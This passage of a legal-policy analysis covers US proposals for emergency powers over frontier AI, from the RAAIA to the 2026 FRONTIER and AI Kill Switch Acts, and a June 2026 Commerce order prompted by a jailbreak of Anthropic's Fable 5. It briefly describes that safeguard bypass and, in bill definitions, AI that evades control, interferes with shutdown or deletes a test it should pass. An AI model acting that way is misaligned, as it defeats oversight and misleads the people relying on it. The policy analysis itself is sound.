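Chilson's other main charge was that six paragraphs of the bill were written to avoid any check by Congress or the courts. The paragraphs, which Mowshowitz reproduced, deal with FAISA's rules, such as compute thresholds and permit criteria, and one states that nothing in the section limits the emergency powers.

#### The Congressional Review Act

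The Congressional Review Act of 1996 lets Congress cancel a new regulation by passing a joint resolution, which the president can veto. Major rules normally take effect after a 60-day wait. The RAAIA would let the Administrator skip the wait when delay would increase a major security risk. Existing law already lets the president do this in emergencies. Congress could still cancel the rule afterward, so Chilson exaggerated when he wrote in Reason that the bill would exempt the Administrator from the 1996 act.

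Mowshowitz, who defended most of the bill, objected much more strongly to its next paragraph. After Congress cancels a rule, an agency may not reissue it in substantially the same form. Under the RAAIA, a rule would count as different if FAISA changed one important threshold or consequence by at least 20%. If Congress rejected a threshold of 10^24 FLOP, FAISA could try again with 1.2 × 10^24, or with 0.8 × 10^24, which would be stricter than the rejected rule. Mowshowitz called this "clearly shenanigans" and wanted the provision removed. He suggested that an agency should instead label a rule that might resemble a rejected one, so that Congress could quickly reject it.

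#### Major questions

Under the major questions doctrine, courts expect clear permission from Congress before an agency decides a matter of great economic or political importance. In 2022 the Supreme Court used the doctrine to limit the Environmental Protection Agency's power over carbon emissions from power plants. The RAAIA stated that Congress intended to give FAISA authority to use all the methods in the act to reduce major security risks, and that courts should interpret the act broadly.

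This language supplied what the doctrine demands, since Congress itself would have voted for it, though Chilson saw it as a way around the courts. A general instruction to read a statute broadly might not persuade a skeptical judge, but the emergency provisions did not depend on it, because they explicitly named a moratorium and the seizure of weights. That would make them easier to defend in court than Trump's emergency tariffs, which relied on a statute that never mentioned tariffs.

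#### The standard of review

A court reviewing a regulation usually asks whether the agency acted lawfully and gave good reasons. The RAAIA set a harder test for anyone challenging a rule that made FAISA's definitions or scoring criteria stricter. A judge could weaken or cancel such a rule only on "clear and convincing evidence" that the Administrator had exceeded his authority or that the change would pose no major security risk. A developer would find it almost impossible to prove the absence of such a risk for a new technology. Chilson also said the bill created a "one-way ratchet" because it made rules easy to tighten and hard to loosen.

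These clauses concern ordinary rules, but they could have allowed a moratorium without a declared emergency. The Administrator could have tightened the permit criteria until no advanced model qualified and put the change into effect immediately. Developers who challenged it could rarely have met the required standard, and the limits of two months and one year would not have applied. Chilson's criticism is therefore most persuasive about the permit system, which could have produced a longer halt than the powers he called dictatorial.

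### The severability clause

Most large statutes contain a severability clause, which keeps the rest of the law in force if a court strikes down one part. The RAAIA's version began by warning that even a short interruption in enforcement could allow catastrophic harm. It directed courts to amend any part they found unconstitutional so that the part reduced major security risks as far as the Constitution permitted. Matt Mittelsteadt read the clause as nearly a claim that "AI is too scary to follow the constitution", although it kept courts' amendments within constitutional limits.

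Mowshowitz first found the language alarming, then decided it was good law. He argued that Congress would only be asking judges to preserve its purpose. The text supports him over Mittelsteadt, because it contains no instruction for courts to ignore the Constitution. But US courts generally refuse to rewrite statutes. A judge who found the power to seize weights unconstitutional might read it narrowly if the words allowed, but would probably strike it down rather than draft a replacement.

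### Green-Lowe's letter and the question of alternatives

Green-Lowe's letter to Reason, dated July 8, 2024, called Chilson's article deeply misleading. Besides its point about the two-month limit, the letter made two corrections, and neither fully succeeds. Green-Lowe wrote that the bill explicitly exempted benign systems such as weather forecasting models. According to Mowshowitz, though, the bill listed weather forecasting among the uses that qualified for a fast-track form of less than two pages, which is a light burden but still an application.

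Chilson had also claimed that open-source projects would have to verify and track all their users. Green-Lowe answered that they would pay no application fees and that regulators would have to treat them fairly, but this did not address the tracking. Deployment permits would depend partly on plans to trace, monitor and shut down a system, and Mowshowitz pointed out that a developer who publishes weights cannot do these things. He concluded that a high-concern model with open weights could not reasonably qualify for a permit, and thought this was the right result.

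Mowshowitz defended the emergency power by asking critics what else a president should do if he believed an AI system posed an imminent threat to human survival, and whether he should ask Congress to pass a law. Mowshowitz expected a president to stop such a system whether or not a statute allowed it. He preferred to acknowledge the power in law rather than have a president improvise it, and he saw regular elections as the democratic check.

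Green-Lowe later argued that emergency orders would be useful when a rogue AI or reckless developer needed days or weeks to seize power. In his view, Congress would have time to legislate if people lost control to AI gradually, and no government could react if an AI system became vastly more capable almost at once. He feared that without a plan, officials would either hesitate or overreact, for instance by nationalizing all advanced AI in response to a minor threat.

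Both men make a good case for a way to stop a dangerous system quickly, but neither shows that the power needs to be as broad as the RAAIA's. A danger that develops over days or weeks justifies an immediate order against the system concerned. A year-long moratorium would instead give Congress time to write permanent rules, and it could reasonably require a vote much sooner. Elections are also a weak check on an order that could begin and end between them.

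Jules Robins, the only other person to take up Mowshowitz's public request to read the bill, called it "hugely positive" if Congress would seriously consider it. His worry was instead that some of the bill's checks would get in the way of safety. The bill gave FAISA's Deputy Administrator for Public Interest legal standing to object when the agency's head was not cautious enough, but Robins feared that confidentiality rules might stop the deputy from acting. He also thought that some penalties were too light, and that developers might one day train frontier models on scattered ordinary computers that FAISA could not easily track.

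Robins accepted that the act could lead to overreach, but doubted that any framework could handle the unknowns of advanced AI without that risk. His support depended on officials sharing the act's purpose. The bill offered less protection against an official who used the same discretion to favor one company. The kind of check Robins praised guards against too little caution, but a developer facing an unjustified order would need someone with the authority to stop it.

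### The 2025 version and the end of the Center

The RAAIA still had no congressional sponsor when Chilson's article appeared. On April 29, 2025, the Center released a successor, the Responsible AI Act. Green-Lowe described it as more "Republican-friendly", with a larger role for private auditors and less bureaucracy. The act would exempt narrow AI systems and developers who spent less than $1 billion on training (Center for AI Policy, 2025). A new Frontier AI Administration would review the auditors' findings before issuing deployment permits.

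The new bill kept the emergency powers and, like the Gladstone plan, included compensation for innocent parties. This could matter to companies because the Constitution might not guarantee them payment if FAISA destroyed their hardware in an emergency. In *United States v. Caltex* (1952), the Supreme Court denied compensation for oil facilities that the US Army had destroyed in Manila so that advancing Japanese forces could not use them.

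The Center for AI Policy's *Model Legislation* (2025) acknowledged that the bill was ambitious compared with what Congress was discussing, but called it something like the minimum needed to protect humanity. By then the Center had held 406 meetings with congressional offices and grown to ten employees, but it had not found enough money to continue. Green-Lowe warned that it would close without new funding within 30 days, and the funding did not come. As the organization wound down, its *AI Policy Weekly #77* reported that in the Center's last normal week an analyst had finished estimating what the model legislation would cost the government and private companies.

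## From export controls to a proposed emergency order, 2025 to 2026

The federal government was removing controls on AI when the Center for AI Policy released its second bill in April 2025. The next month, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind Biden's AI export rule, saying the rule "would have stifled American innovation", according to *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) in the online law journal Just Security. Thirteen months later, an order from the same department led Anthropic to switch off its two newest models for all customers worldwide.

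### The order of June 12, 2026

The administration's approach changed after Anthropic announced in April 2026 that its Mythos model was unusually good at hacking. On June 2, Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order that told agencies to design a voluntary framework for the most capable models. Developers could give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. An earlier draft reportedly set the period at 90 days, but Trump withdrew it over concerns about competition with China, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026). Section 3(c) of the signed order ruled out using the framework as authority for mandatory licensing of new models. The order did not address what would happen to a developer that declined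 to take part.

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on June 9, and Mythos 5 to a small group of partners working on cyber defense. The two share an underlying model, but Fable has stronger safeguards against misuse. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had helped test Fable and approved its release (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026).

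Three days after the release, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either model. The rule applied inside the United States too, even to Anthropic's foreign employees. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone that evening.

Lutnick's stated reason was that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models. The immediate cause was a report by Amazon researchers who had found a "jailbreak", a way around a model's safeguards. Fable had identified several software vulnerabilities for them and written code showing how to exploit one.

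Anthropic argued in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that a narrow jailbreak did not justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later reported that every model Anthropic tested could produce the same exploit code, including its own less capable Haiku 4.5. According to Fortune (2026), officials still maintained that the bypass unlocked dangerous capabilities. Anthropic had a commercial interest in playing down the finding, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts supported its position in an open letter. Commerce did not publish its evidence at the time, so outsiders could not check the government's claim.

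On June 26 Lutnick allowed selected US organizations and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5 again. He lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a filter that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, though it also blocked harmless requests more often. DW reported that Lutnick wrote that the company had agreed to look for security risks and address them proactively.

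### Why critics called it licensing without a statute

Lutnick relied on a 2018 law that lets Commerce control emerging technologies, and on a regulation about foreign military intelligence. The law firm Mayer Brown, in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), found little precedent for either use. Commerce had never before treated an AI model itself as a controlled technology. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, it had also said that using software remotely, without receiving the code, was not an export. A pending bill would give Commerce power over remote access, which suggests that the bill's sponsors thought it lacked that power. The intelligence regulation concerned particular countries, while the letter covered foreigners from every country.

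A customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that the order exceeded the government's authority. But Commerce withdrew the controls after 18 days, much faster than courts usually decide such cases.

Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at Commerce, defended the order before a House committee in July. He said it was based on the government's own evaluation of the risk and had not needed review by other departments. When asked how the government could make the next company cooperate, he said developers now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the executive order's voluntary route, S&P Global (2026) reported.

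His answer supports the charge of hidden licensing better than the June letter does, because it connects the voluntary framework to a penalty. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, made that charge in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), citing OpenAI's release of GPT-5.6. At the government's request, OpenAI released the model only to a small group on June 26, then launched it widely after officials approved in July. No statute required OpenAI to wait, but it had just watched Anthropic withdraw its two newest models and had good reason to agree. Developers also had less protection than a licensing law would usually give them, since they had no published criteria, deadline or right of appeal.

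The Center for American Progress feared that a president could use this arrangement to favor allies, for example by giving the Republican National Committee early access to a model and refusing it to the Democrats. It accepted that the action against Anthropic might have been legitimate, and that the government might need a temporary power to restrict a model. It wanted Congress to put that power into law, with disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override. Anthropic also supported a power to block unsafe releases, provided the process was set by statute, fair and based on technical facts.

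Four members of the House wrote to Lutnick on June 18. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), a letter published by Rep. Liccardo's office, they asked for the order's legal basis and the technical evidence behind it. They also asked whether Anthropic had been given a chance to fix the problem and what would persuade Commerce to lift the order. Two of the four, Jay Obernolte and Ted Lieu, introduced separate bills on July 23 that would create an emergency power over AI.

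### The emergency order in the FRONTIER Act

Obernolte, a California Republican, sponsored the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, was one of its five original cosponsors, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Most of the bill deals with safety plans, audits and incident reports. Section 8 contains the emergency order and addresses several of the questions in the June letter. The government would have to give its reasons, normally let the developer fix the problem first, and state the conditions for lifting the order.

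#### Trigger

The Secretary of Commerce could act on finding that a frontier model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model in one of these ways:

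- It helps someone develop or release a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon, and the help is not publicly available.
- Without meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". Read literally, this covers a present risk of a disaster that is not itself imminent. A Secretary could argue that a model already capable of helping to make a bioweapon presents a risk today, even if nobody is trying to use it that way. A judge might require something closer to an actual emergency, because the word "imminent" ordinarily suggests one, but the definition sets no minimum probability and no time by which the harm must be expected.

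Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire a licensed outside assessor. An assessor who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to report it, according to the sponsors' *Section-by-Section Summary*, from the Office of Rep. Trahan. This referral rule could bring dangers to the Secretary's attention.

#### Scope

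An order could suspend or restrict a model's development, its release or its use inside the company. It could therefore cover a dangerous system that the developer had never sold, which export controls would struggle to reach. The Secretary could also impose a narrower restriction, such as blocking one group of users until the developer added a safeguard. The order would also cover fine-tuned versions of the model and later models trained substantially on its outputs.

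Each order must name the developer and the model, so the bill contains no general moratorium. The Secretary could achieve a similar result by ordering every developer to stop, but would need a separate basis for each order. He could not seize weights or hardware. An order would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act with them, so someone who had independently downloaded published weights could keep using them.

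The bill counts a model as frontier if its training took more than 10^26 operations, nearly five times the outside estimate for GPT-4. Officials could raise that threshold but not lower it, whereas the Gladstone plan would have let its regulator do both. Under the FRONTIER Act, the emergency power could therefore miss a dangerous model trained efficiently enough to stay below the threshold. A developer might also argue that officials cannot stop a training run before it passes 10^26 operations, because no frontier model exists until then.

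#### From a provisional order to a final one

The Secretary would begin with a provisional order, which requires only a preliminary determination of the danger. He must first give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless he explains in writing that the risk is too urgent. The order takes effect when the developer receives it. If the developer waits until the last moment to ask for a hearing, the longest version of the timetable runs like this:

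- Day 0: the Secretary serves the provisional order.
- Day 10: the developer asks for a hearing.
- Day 40: the Secretary's deadline for ruling on the request.
- Day 45: the provisional order lapses, unless a final order has replaced it.
- Day 135: a final order issued on day 45 lapses, unless the Secretary renews it.

An earlier request shortens the first stage. If the developer asks on day 1, the Secretary must rule by day 31, and the provisional order lapses seven days after the ruling. He cannot issue a final order until he has ruled, or until the ten days have passed without a request. If he has not ruled by day 45, the restriction ends with no final order to replace it, and he cannot issue another provisional order on the same facts.

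A final order requires a written finding that states its factual basis. It lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it any number of times if he makes a new finding based on current facts. Three renewals would extend the halt to day 405 without a vote in Congress, which the RAAIA would have required after a year. The FRONTIER Act instead requires the Secretary to lift the order once the danger has passed, and gives him 14 days to answer a developer who asks him to lift it.

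#### When a court can intervene

While an order is only provisional, no court could review or suspend it, except on constitutional claims. The developer would have to rely on the hearing, where the Secretary must show that "adequate evidence" supports the order. But the Secretary can appoint the hearing officer, so the department that issued the order would also judge it.

Once the Secretary issues a final order, the developer can sue in the federal district court in Washington. The court must set a schedule within 10 days and can cancel the order if it was unlawful or arbitrary, the usual test for agency decisions. The order stays in force during the case unless the court suspends it. A court might first intervene soon after day 10 if the developer did not ask for a hearing, but it might have to wait until day 45. A halt as long as the one in June would be over by then. If the Secretary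 let a provisional order expire without issuing a final one, the developer might never get an ordinary court ruling on whether the facts justified the provisional order.

The constitutional exception allows a claim that section 8 itself, or the Secretary's structure or authority under the act, violates the Constitution. A developer could bring such a claim on day 0. The exception less clearly covers a complaint about a particular order, for instance that the Secretary issued it to punish a company for its political speech. The wording refers to the law and the Secretary's authority, not to individual orders.

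Each violation of an order could cost up to $10 million, and each day counts as a separate violation. Anyone who willfully violated an order could also face 10 years in prison, the minimum sentence the RAAIA proposed for a comparable offense.

#### The exclusive means

Subsection (l) would make section 8 the only way for any federal official, "including the President", to restrict a frontier model because it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. No other law could authorize such a restriction unless it expressly referred to section 8. Under Justice Jackson's opinion in the steel case, a president who ignored subsection (l) would be acting where presidential authority is weakest.

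The clause would bar emergency uses of the Defense Production Act and IEEPA against the most serious dangers, but it might not have stopped the June order. Lutnick cited foreign military intelligence as his reason, and the clause applies only if catastrophic risk is a substantial part of the government's reasoning. A developer would have to show that the official explanation was incomplete, which is difficult when the evidence is secret.

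Oddly, it also leaves the president with fewer legal options against a larger threat. If a model threatened 30 people, he could still try any other law that seemed to fit, but if it threatened 3,000, he would have only section 8, which doesn't let him seize the weights or close a data center.

### Comparison with the 2024 powers

| | Gladstone plan, March 2024 | RAAIA, April 2024 | FRONTIER Act, July 2026 |
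|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Fast-moving incident that could do irreversible harm to national security | AI-related national security risk | Imminent catastrophic risk |
| Holder | For Congress to define | FAISA Administrator, then the president | Secretary of Commerce |
| Scope | Licences, specific activities, precautions; general moratorium | Permits, weights, hardware; general moratorium | Development, release and internal use of named models |
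| Duration | No limit in the executive summary | Two months; up to a year with the president; longer with Congress | Up to 45 days, then renewable periods of 90 days |
| Review | Lawsuits for economic losses | No fast hearing described for emergency orders | Hearing at Commerce; court review after a final order |

The FRONTIER Act has the narrowest scope of the three and the most detailed procedures. It omits the compensation that the Gladstone plan offered, so a developer that lost six weeks of sales to a mistaken provisional order would bear the cost.

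### The AI Kill Switch Act

Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, sponsored the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), another House bill. They introduced it days after OpenAI disclosed what it called an "unprecedented" cyber incident, as Politico reported in *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026).

The bill would require developers to maintain the technical ability to stop a model from running, cut off its users and shut it down completely. The requirement would apply to companies that earned at least $500 million in the previous year from AI systems whose computing cost exceeded $100 million, if they offered such a system to others. A company that did not offer any of its models to others would be exempt, although it could still lose control of one.

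The Secretary of Homeland Security would hold the emergency power, acting through the federal cybersecurity agency and consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence. The Homeland Security Secretary could issue an order only after deciding that a "covered incident" had happened. These incidents include a loss of control, interference with a lawful shutdown, and unintended behavior that kills at least 10 people or causes $100 million in damage.

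The damage thresholds are much lower than in the FRONTIER Act, and some incidents need not hurt anyone. The definition of loss of control covers any system that, outside structured testing, pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend. A coding assistant that deleted a test it was supposed to pass might qualify. The bill requires a proportionate response, which offers some protection against shutting a model down over such an event. But the bill would give officials no power to act if they discovered that a model could design a pathogen before anyone had misused it. The jailbreak behind the June order probably would not have qualified as an incident either.

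The actions listed in the bill all concern running or using a system, so it is doubtful that the bill would authorize the government to stop a training run. It would, however, require the government to verify compliance, for example by inspecting a developer's facilities, and developers that did not comply could face penalties of up to $20 million a day.

An order under Lieu's bill has no expiry date. The developer has 48 hours to ask for reconsideration, and the Secretary has five days to answer, with silence counting as a refusal. The developer can also go to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order, without waiting for a final version. A company challenging an order would thus reach a court sooner under Lieu's bill, but could remain under the order longer if it lost.

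If Congress passed both bills unchanged, they could conflict. The Kill Switch Act does not refer to section 8, so a developer might argue that Homeland Security had no authority over an incident that also posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A short cross-reference would solve the problem.

### Objections to the two bills

The threshold of 50 deaths or injuries in Obernolte's bill may seem too high for a power meant to prevent disasters. California's frontier AI law uses nearly the same definition, but to decide which risks developers must disclose. Because Obernolte's bill counts each incident separately, a model that caused a series of smaller accidents could escape an order even if the total harm were enormous. This is less of a problem for a single large attack, since officials could act on a foreseeable risk before anyone was hurt. The vague meaning of "present" also makes the threshold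 easier to meet than it appears.

A better-founded worry is that Commerce might not know enough to use the power well. The bill creates an Under Secretary for AI Security to advise on orders, but the sponsors' summary mentions no funding for the office. The Secretary must consult the Under Secretary but can ignore the advice. He can also order a halt without a technical assessment unless he has published methods for making one. Section 8 does not mention the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce unit that already tests frontier models.

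After the events of June, political misuse is the most serious objection. The president can dismiss the Secretary of Commerce, and an order lasting a few weeks could spoil a company's product launch or help a rival. The FRONTIER Act would make misuse harder to hide, since Congress would have to receive each order and its basis within three days. But the public would see only final orders, renewals and decisions to lift a restriction, and the first 45 days could pass without an independent judge examining the evidence. Letting a court hear an urgent request within a week or two would reduce the danger of abuse while leaving the order in force until the court decided.

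The Center for American Progress called both bills early attempts at the framework it wanted, but neither includes the congressional override it suggested.

### Where the bills stood in December 2026

Neither bill had become law by early December 2026. House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Both emergency bills will expire with the current Congress on January 3, 2027, unless they pass first. Members who want the FRONTIER Act for its emergency order would also have to accept a disputed provision that would bar states from adding their own rules on frontier developers' transparency, audits and incident reports.

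The administration meanwhile relied on the voluntary framework that the June executive order had called for. It reportedly finished the framework in early August but declined to make it public, according to the Center for American Progress. The government cannot use a voluntary framework to force a company to stop, so in an emergency it would still need the company's cooperation or the older laws that Lutnick used in June.
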